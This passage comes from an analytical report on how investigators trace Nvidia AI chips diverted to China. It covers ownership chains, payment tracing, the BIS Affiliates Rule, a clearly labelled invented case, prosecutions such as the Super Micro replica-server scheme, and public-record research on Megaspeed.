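The calculation also treats the fields as independent, which they often aren't for shell companies. Firms that set up companies may give thousands of clients the same address and director. If 10,000 companies in the register use Wan Kiu's address and half of them have its director, those two agreements add only about 7 points instead of 23. Even with a matching name, the total falls to about 20, and the pair goes to a reviewer. An investigator who uses average values of u for such addresses will find many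 false matches.

Two different companies can also share an address and a director because one group controls both. Merging their records would attribute the chips to the wrong company, though the link between the companies may be what the investigator needs for the next step.

### Ownership through several layers

The investigator looks up the buyer's shareholders, then the shareholders of any companies among them, and continues upward until reaching people, a government, or a country that keeps ownership information secret. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect much of this information before a sale, including shareholding percentages and directors' names, and compare it with the government's lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can automate the search but may miss an owner if its data are incomplete or old. Some ownership structures remain hard to interpret even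 after a long search. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, found a web of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed that may have ties to China.

Investigators can measure ownership through layers of companies by share of profits or by control. Multiplying the stakes gives the share of profits. If a parent owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 55 percent of the buyer, the parent's share of the buyer's profits is 33 percent. But the parent also controls the buyer, because it can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the buyer. For attribution, control usually matters more.

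BIS adopted a rule close to this second calculation in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. Until then, the restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not apply to its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could evade the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary, and BIS repeatedly had to add these subsidiaries to the list. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The Treasury Department had long applied the same test to sanctions.

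In BIS's example, listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 percent of company C, which adds up to 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. Company C owns half of company D, so the restrictions also apply to D, even though multiplying the stakes gives A and B only 25 percent of D. Once the restrictions apply to a company, its full stake in any other company counts toward that company's 50 percent threshold. An investigator can therefore mark every listed company, add up the stakes that marked companies hold in each unmarked company, mark any company whose total is at least 50 percent, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

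A sharp threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. If a listed company holds 49 percent of C and no other listed company has a stake, the rule does not cover C or anything C owns. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag, and it can still list such a company by name.

The rule would also create what BIS calls "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a transaction. A seller could be liable for a mistake even without knowing about the listed owner. BIS expected the main change to add only 170 license applications a year, but sellers would have to investigate the owners of many more customers.

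The Affiliates Rule is not in force in December 2026. BIS published it on September 30, 2025, and suspended it for a year from November 10. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. For now, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is again free of Entity List restrictions unless BIS lists it too. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because the chip rules already require a license when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, whether or not any company in the group is on a list.

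### Following the payment

Every export "has a related financial transaction," BIS said in a remark that MassPoint quotes. The investigator first matches the seller's invoice to an incoming transfer by amount, date and reference number, then compares the account holder with the buyer. If they are the same, the investigator looks for where the buyer got the money. A company with $100,000 in capital cannot pay for $20 million of servers by itself, and a large deposit a few days earlier may show who supplied the money. Where bank-secrecy law permits, the investigator can repeat the process with that sender's account.

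Whoever paid for the servers does not always own them. The money may have come from a bank loan, a leasing company, or a customer paying in advance for computing time. Contracts and later payments help investigators tell these cases apart. A lender should receive repayments, and a customer should receive computing time. A payer who receives neither has probably bought the servers through somebody else.

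In 2023 BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, listed warning signs in a joint notice on *Global Evasion of U.S. Export Controls*. One is a last-minute change that sends a payment through a new country or company when it was due to come from a country of concern. Others are payments from companies at likely transshipment points and a buyer paying far above the market price. Another is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller, when the goods are consigned to that bank and the invoice leaves out the actual user. FinCEN and BIS caution that no single sign proves wrongdoing, and several fit honest trade through Singapore or Hong Kong.

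A bank that suspects a customer of evading export controls must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. In a joint notice, FinCEN and BIS ask banks to include the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT," which marks the report as relevant to export controls. FinCEN says BIS uses these reports in its investigations. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*, banks filed reports on nearly $1 billion of suspicious activity after two earlier alerts about Russia. Those reports gave BIS agents leads and supported additions to the Entity List. Some of the activity may have been lawful, since the figure measures what banks found suspicious.

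Banks also have a reason to look into a payment before processing it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance to Financial Institutions* explains that a bank may not finance goods if it knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur.

### Testing the buyer's story

A buyer that has clear ownership and pays with its own money can still lie about its plans. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists checks for sellers that investigators can also use. These include whether the company's line of business fits the order, whether its phone number belongs to another country, whether the English and foreign-language versions of its website differ in suspicious ways, and whether its address is a home, a virtual office or a law firm.

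Some warning signs are too broad to prove much. BIS tells sellers to check whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and treats it as a red flag if the customer had received no advanced chips before then. But ChatGPT was released the following month and set off a boom in AI companies, so many honest buyers are just as new. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, because a capable smuggler can create or buy a company whose business would justify the order. They would have auditors with local expertise do this check, since customers may falsify the records they submit.

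A data center is harder to fake than a company. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data center that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It treats an operator's failure to confirm that the site has enough power, cooling or space as a red flag, and recommends visits by the supplier or an independent auditor. It also advises closer checks on data centers of 10 megawatts or more. A server with eight high-end chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling, which is far more than many diversions would involve.

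### An invented case: 128 servers

The company and all the records in this case are invented. Sorrel Compute registers in Malaysia in November 2025 with $100,000 in capital. In March 2026, before the United States begins requiring licenses for most sales to Malaysia, it orders 128 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, 72 from a reseller in California and 56 from one in Singapore. Neither reseller knows about the other order. Sorrel says it will rent out computing power from a data center near Kuala Lumpur.

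| Record | Servers through California | Servers through Singapore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers' invoices to Sorrel | 72 | 56 | 128 |
| US export filings | 72 | 60 | 132 |
| Air waybills to Kuala Lumpur | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| Warehouse receipts in Malaysia | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| Data center's inventory | 72 | 40 | 112 |

The export filings list four extra servers, which turn out to be in the Singapore reseller's warehouse, with the right serial numbers. The filing for the Singapore shipment names the reseller as the recipient, so a search of American filings for "Sorrel" would have found only 72 servers.

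A second, more serious gap is that the Singapore reseller invoiced 56 servers but sent only 40 to Malaysia. The freight forwarder has a waybill for 16 crates of "computer parts" to Hong Kong, and the serial numbers on the packing list match those on Sorrel's invoice. This suggests that the other 16 servers went to Hong Kong, though they might just be late.

The waybills, receipts and inventory agree on the remaining 112 servers, but the data center's grid connection is too small to run them all at full load. Each server would draw 10 kilowatts, or 1,120 in total, and the connection provides 500. That is enough for 50 servers without cooling, or 38 if cooling and other equipment add 30 percent. At least 62 of the servers in the inventory therefore cannot be running there at full load.

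Sorrel might be waiting for a larger power connection, so the investigator asks the utility, which has no application for one on file. The site's June electricity bill shows 216,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of 300 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 23 servers at full load, with the same allowance for cooling. The investigator can't get an exact count from the bill, because lightly used servers draw less power, but it is a strong reason to inspect the site. BIS's 10-megawatt threshold would not have led anyone to examine an order this small.

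The investigator next finds that a Singapore holding company owns 55 percent of Sorrel, and that a technology company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of the holding company and therefore controls Sorrel. The Shenzhen company is not on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would not apply even if it were in force. The sales still needed a license because Sorrel's ultimate parent is in China, and neither reseller applied for one.

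The payments point to the same company. Sorrel received $22 million from Wan Kiu Data in Hong Kong and six days later paid the California reseller $21.6 million from its own account. There is no loan agreement for the $22 million, and Sorrel has repaid none of it. The Singapore reseller expected $16.8 million from a bank in Shenzhen, but the buyer changed the arrangement a day before the due date and Wan Kiu paid instead. Wan Kiu's address belongs to a firm that sets up companies, so the name match needs human review. The reviewer finds Wan Kiu's registration number in its bank's customer file and confirms the match with the Hong Kong register, which lists the Shenzhen company as the sole shareholder.

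The evidence that the Shenzhen company controlled and financed the purchase is now strong, but the location of the servers is much less certain. The last record of the 16 diverted machines is the waybill to Hong Kong, and the investigator cannot tell from the papers which of the other 112 are still in Malaysia. Finding out requires a visit to the data center to read the serial numbers and, on running machines, to check the chips by attestation.

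## What did the prosecutions over diverted chips reveal?

American prosecutors brought at least six criminal cases between August 2025 and December 2026 over Nvidia chips allegedly meant for China. Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Court papers give the most detailed public accounts of how investigators connect chips to a hidden buyer, but most are still allegations. The clearest exceptions are the guilty pleas of a Texas businessman, his company, and a broker in the case about the server maker Super Micro. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five of the American cases. It also mentions judgments and a court's decision to exclude key evidence, without identifying the cases.

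### Small companies with large orders

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the description of the goods and the names of the recipients on the shipping papers. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026.

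The same investigation led to charges against two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. This is the case mentioned earlier involving alleged straw purchasers and American warehouses. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN," a company that does not exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. A search of export filings for AI chips would have missed them. Yuan allegedly helped organize people to inspect the relabeled goods and, after federal authorities detained a shipment, discussed what story would get it released.

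In a Florida case, the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a company that had never taken part in a real estate transaction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names its owners as Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Ho, Li, Brian Raymond and Jing Chen allegedly sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a further export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and another of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The announcement does not name the Chinese buyers.

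A seller that compared Janford's line of business with its order would have had clear reason to question it. But prosecutors allege that Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama and knew where they were going. A KYC check can't stop a scheme when the person responsible for the check is part of it. The sale from Alabama to Florida was also domestic, so it would normally have left no federal record.

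The case against Greg Lui, whom federal agents arrested on October 1, 2026, is much larger. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. The indictment, as described in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), alleges that Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named permitted users for them, and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. In one transaction, he allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each.

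Between January and October 2024, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million. Shipping companies normally carry other people's servers, so payments this large should have made a bank or a seller ask whose money it was. The export papers would have raised less suspicion. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors acknowledge that the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left, because Malaysia and Singapore did not then require licenses.

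An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government." That claim is more specific about the recipient than the charge of smuggling servers to China, and prosecutors would not need to prove it to convict him.

Export records are most prominent in the case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, California. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that those records indicated at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports ran from October 2022, when the controls began, to July 2025. Prosecutors need other evidence to show that the goods went on to China.

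### An order that failed the checks

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that English and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, planned to send the servers there. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million in advance.

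The plan ran into trouble before a compliance review, when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale never went through. In April 2024, English tried to order 500 more servers from the same seller for a different Thai company, but that attempt also failed.

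Nvidia told CRN that the case proved "our due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The process did work in this case, since no chips moved. But prosecutors didn't file charges until March 2026, more than two years after the seller had raised its doubts, and English tried again within months of the first refusal.

Much of the published evidence of intent comes from text messages. When Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He also assured Kelly that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

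Singapore prosecutes this kind of lie to a supplier as a crime in itself. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following month that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. A fraud charge can succeed without establishing the final destination, which is the information tracing requires.

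Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China, EconoTimes reports.

### Super Micro and the replica servers

The biggest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the men deceived the company.

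In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, order servers as if for the company's own use. Prosecutors say many of the servers went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The servers' chips included H100s, H200s and B200s.

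Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that press reports often describe as the size of the diversion. The March announcement gives an amount for the diversion only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. The full amount may be far higher, but prosecutors had not yet given a figure.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team held back shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, explains how Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and get around the audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data center space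 for its purchases.

The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Super Micro servers for an audit in August 2025. The real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers that month, according to EconoTimes.

Some of the same replicas reappeared when the US Department of Commerce inspected Company-1's purchases. On December 18, 2025, the day before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the replicas and the boxes, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Prosecutors describe all this as an attempt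 to pass the inspection, but they did not say in their announcement whether the officials were convinced.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large.

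On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the scheme served Megaspeed, Megaspeed's customers, and others. Megaspeed is the Singapore company that was at the center of the Senate hearing five days earlier. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Shao financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments to China, and some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for.

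In March, prosecutors described the intermediary, the route and the hair dryer, but they did not publicly name the alleged financier or the company behind the orders until nine months later. It seems easier to establish that chips left their lawful owner than who owns them now.

### What a serial number on a sticker proves

Anyone who buys a server also receives its serial number, so a smuggler always has the correct numbers to put on replicas. An inspector who finds the right sticker in the right warehouse learns only that somebody there had the sticker or the number. Checking more stickers does not help. If Company-1's replicas carried the right numbers, all 2,107 could have matched even if every real server was in China.

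Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, and to test whether the equipment works. The second check is more useful because a replica cannot run a program. Attestation goes further than this test by also identifying the chip.

Inspectors could test a random sample of the servers. If a fraction *f* of the servers are replicas and inspectors pick *n* at random from a large stock, the probability that they miss every replica is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When all the servers are replicas, one test is enough. When one in ten is a replica, 22 tests give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, and 44 give 99 percent. The inspectors have to choose the machines themselves. They also need a power supply, which a warehouse full of sealed boxes may not have, and that may be one reason to keep replicas there.

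Avellar and Grunewald also rate as highly effective asking a buyer to send back particular chips at short notice. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls, and honest data centers would dislike the interruption. But a smuggler would have to get the requested chip back from China, because relabeling a different one would not work.

A cruder check is whether the buyer had enough electricity to run the servers. If the 2,107 servers held eight chips each, they would draw about 21 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. Few new companies have access to that much power. Company-1 could have replied that the servers were waiting for space, and the alleged false leases would have supported that story. But at the price Lui allegedly paid, the servers would have cost roughly $590 million, a lot to spend on equipment that sits unused.

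Serial numbers remain useful for tracing a genuine server backward, and they can also expose a replica. If a repair shop received a server with the same number that an inspector had just read in a warehouse in another country, at least one of the two servers would have to carry a false number. Someone would have to compare the repair file with the inspection report to notice the duplicate.

### What exposed each scheme

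The table lists the American cases by the date of the first alleged export. No chips moved in the Georgia case, so it is listed by the start of the alleged conspiracy. The time shown for each case runs from that date to the first public charge or, for Hsu, to his plea. The alleged Florida conspiracy began in September 2023, about a year before its first alleged export.

| Case | Buyer or user on paper | Alleged recipient | Time to charge or plea | Evidence prosecutors have described | Latest reported status |
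|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Buyers in China | 34 months | Export records | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| English, Zheng and Kelly, Georgia | Two Thai companies | Buyers in China | 34 months (no chips shipped) | Text messages, emails, signed certificates | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| EarthMade, California | Permitted users abroad | Buyers in China | About three years | Payments, false end-user papers | Lui arrested in October 2026 |
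| Super Micro | Company-1 | Megaspeed and customers in China | About two years | Messages, false documents, camera footage | Sun guilty, Liaw awaiting trial, Chang at large, Shao charged in December 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | False recipients | Buyers in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | 12 months | Bank transfers, shipping papers | Hsu and his company guilty, Gong and Yuan charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Janford Realtor | Buyers in China | 13 months | Bank transfers, false contracts, stopped exports | Four people charged in November 2025 |

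Bank transfers are the most useful records for connecting a buyer on paper with somebody else. In the Texas and Florida cases the money came from China, and in Lui's it came from companies that had no obvious reason to buy servers. The Florida prosecutors charged Ho with nine counts of money laundering and Raymond with seven, which suggests that they can document individual payments well. A transfer does not establish where the chips went, but it is hard to explain away when the payer's name differs from the one on the invoice.

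Prosecutors need messages to show what the defendants knew and so prove that a violation was willful. An investigator who only wants to know who has the chips could often do without proof of intent, so messages are less important for tracing than their prominence in these cases suggests. They are also the least available of the records, since no one can routinely search private chats.

Export records seem to have been most useful for counting shipments once investigators already had a suspect. In several cases the papers were false, and in Lui's case they looked valid. In the Super Micro case, inspectors saw a warehouse full of plausible boxes, but the site visits still produced evidence because a camera recorded people handling thousands of fakes in preparation.

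The Justice Department's announcements of the Texas, Florida, Georgia and Super Micro cases do not disclose whether the investigations began with a tip, a bank's report, a seller's complaint or a routine comparison of records. Prosecutors have good reason to protect informants and methods. In the Georgia and Super Micro cases, sellers' compliance staff had doubts long before anyone was charged, but it is not public whether they alerted the government. None of the announcements credits a routine match between export filings and other records. This is only weak evidence that such checks are ineffective, because the government may not be running many of them.

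### The schemes that nobody has caught

These cases are a poor sample of diversion as a whole, because careless smugglers are easier to catch. In a hypothetical example, half of all smugglers receive money directly from China and half hide its source well. If investigators catch 20 percent of the first group but only 2 percent of the second, ten out of eleven prosecuted cases will involve direct transfers from China. A reader of the indictments would conclude that smugglers are nearly always paid this way, when only half of them are.

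The American cases also overrepresent people whom American agents can arrest. Each of the six has at least one defendant who lived in the United States or was arrested there. If a foreign reseller bought from a foreign distributor and sold to a Chinese company, American agents might have nobody they could arrest, even if the records were equally damning. Chang's absence shows that an indictment alone does not bring a defendant to court.

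Prosecutions lag behind the newest schemes. In the cases where chips moved, the first charges or pleas came one to about three years after the alleged exports began. Diversions that started in 2026 may therefore not reach court until 2027 or later, and by then smugglers may have changed their methods in response to the cases already public.

The Super Micro, Lui and Texas cases appear to cover less than half of the suspected diversion. Together they involve just under $1 billion, counting only the $510 million that prosecutors specified for Super Micro and including some Texas exports that failed. Lui's servers cost about $35,000 per chip if each held eight. At that price, the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count of diverted or missing chips would cost about $10.5 billion. The three cases would then cover about a tenth of the total, or a little over a quarter if everything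 Company-1 bought went to China. The true share could be much higher or lower, because Epoch AI's count also rests on allegations and prices vary a good deal between chips.

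## What can researchers and journalists find in public records?

Reporters and nonprofit researchers rely mainly on Chinese procurement notices, trade data and company registers, and they visit the addresses they find there. Unlike prosecutors, they can't seize phones or obtain bank records by court order. But they also don't need a defendant whom American agents can arrest, so they can study buyers beyond the reach of American courts.

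C4ADS used all three kinds of record in *Covert Compute*, published on September 9, 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China. Its third finding concerned the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports. C4ADS writes that its totals almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents name.

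### Chinese procurement notices

Public universities, institutes and agencies in China generally publish their larger purchases. A tender notice describes what the buyer wants, and an award notice gives the winning seller and usually the price. Buying a restricted chip is legal in mainland China even if exporting it broke American law, so many buyers openly name the model.

Researchers search these notices for the names of chips and servers that would contain them. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Some of the organizations in the documents were on the Entity List for supporting China's military. A notice that names the chip is better evidence than one that names only the server, because manufacturers often sell the same server with different chips.

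Reuters did a narrower search that year, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The search covered tenders fulfilled between November 20, 2023 and February 28, 2024, just after the United States had tightened its rules. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the earthquake administration of Hubei province. They bought the chips from 11 little-known Chinese retailers, inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The server makers said they had complied with the law and would investigate further. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide."

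Reuters could not determine whether the retailers had used old stock. Nvidia's explanation was plausible at the time, because some of these sales closed within weeks of the new rules. It is less convincing for the purchases in *Covert Compute*, which date from July 2025 to January 2026. Few retailers would hold expensive chips for two or three years, though some might sell used ones from a closed data center.

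C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet on the same contracts, gives the total as 11,942,350 renminbi, or about $30,000 a chip. The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, an institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform from Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

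The fact sheet gives three other examples, and none is as clear:

- A Peking University hospital awarded a contract for an AI platform, but the restricted item that C4ADS highlights is an Nvidia network switch.
- Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, and the fact sheet does not name its chip.
- Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its contract, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia designed for China and could lawfully sell there until late 2023.

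If the count of 56 includes chips from contracts like the last one, some of them may never have changed hands, and others may have entered China legally.

The purchases have continued. 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes a newer Reuters study that found four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips in 2025 and 2026. Two do research for the Chinese military. One buyer was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites.

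Even an award notice does not prove delivery. The seller may fail to get the chips or may supply different ones, and outsiders rarely see the receiving report or the payment. Without a serial number, nobody can match the chip to Nvidia's sales ledger, so the notice may identify the present owner but not how the chip got there. Tenders mostly cover the end of a chip's route, whereas export filings cover the start.

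Tenders also miss some of the most important buyers. Private technology companies generally don't have to publish their purchases, and official data conceal the names of some state buyers. When The Wire China counted military-linked contracts won by Nvidia's Chinese partners, it included every contract with a concealed buyer, since concealment generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organization. This is a reasonable way to estimate military ties, but it can't identify who owns a chip.

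### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Companies such as ImportGenius collect customs and shipping records from countries where these are available, and subscribers can search them by company or product. American export filings are confidential, so researchers often have to look for a shipment in the receiving country's records.

Researchers and journalists look for companies that import restricted chips and then export similar goods to China. In 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that imported servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips and sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One route began at Nvidia's Singapore branch and went through Taiwan and Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies. The 50 shipments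 in *Covert Compute* may include some of these six, so the totals can't be added together.

Matching similar imports and exports can mislead, because a company that imports ten servers and exports ten may have exported different ones. Trade data rarely include the serial numbers needed to check. Product descriptions can also mislead. An entry that mentions the H100 could be for a cooling part or an empty server case designed for H100s. The declared value helps distinguish these from chips, since an "H100" declared at $2,000 is almost certainly an accessory.

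False descriptions are a bigger problem, because shippers describe their own goods. A search for Nvidia's products would have missed the allegedly relabeled boxes in the Texas case. Trade data are therefore most useful for finding people who declare their goods honestly, either because they are careless or because their local law permits the shipment.

These may also be the smaller operators. The 50 shipments averaged $268,000, slightly less than the price of one eight-chip server in the Lui case. At the Lui price of about $35,000 a chip, all 50 would contain fewer than 400 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's count of diverted or missing chips. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise reports an investigation that put the trade with Chinese firms in the billions. Public shipment records can help investigators find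 particular companies, but not estimate the total trade.

### Megaspeed

The most revealing use of public records so far is The New York Times' investigation of Megaspeed, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Reporters combined trade data and company registrations with visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews, and traced the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road split off its overseas operation in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed.

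Early the next year, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. The table shows one of these shipments and what the reporters learned about each entry.

| Entry in the trade record, June 27, 2024 | What the reporters learned |
|---|---|
| Importer: Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | A subsidiary of Megaspeed |
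| Importer's address: Klang, Malaysia | A run-down storefront with a construction company's sign |
| Exporter: Aivres Systems, San Jose, California | The US subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to the data firm WireScreen |
| Goods: servers with Nvidia H800 modules | A chip that the United States bars from China |
| Value: $25,416,423 | The source of Megaspeed's money was unclear |
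| Route: Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air | Officials suspected that some chips went on to China but had no conclusive evidence |

Most of the chips came from Aivres. Its parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but legal experts told the reporters that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company. A seller that screened only the names on the order would have found nothing wrong.

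The reporters also visited Megaspeed's offices. In Singapore they found two employees, one of whom said most of the directors and clients were in China. They asked an administrator at Speedmatrix's office, above a shopping mall in Johor, what the company did, and she said it was "not clear."

On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, a Singaporean. The shell company's address was that of an accounting firm, whose staff did not know how to reach him. Nvidia's compliance team had concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders." The sales would have been illegal if Megaspeed were still a Chinese subsidiary.

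Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia was wrong about the shareholders. C4ADS traced the ownership further and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. But an investigator who trusted Megaspeed's filings would have missed one of the people who ran the company. The filings listed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as managing director for only the company's first eight months. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that, according to Singapore's government, she had been chief executive, chairwoman and one of Megaspeed's "key controllers." American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025.

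According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg compared trade documents and company data with the data centers themselves and found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than these sites seemed to hold. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that tens of thousands of chips were missing from the Malaysian sites. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centers.

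This comparison is useful because a company can't easily hide a site large enough to run $4.6 billion worth of servers. At $280,000 for an eight-chip server, that sum would buy about 16,400 servers, which would draw about 164 megawatts at full load, before cooling. However, part of the money may have gone to network equipment, and Megaspeed may have stored some servers or placed them in data centers it did not disclose. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China.

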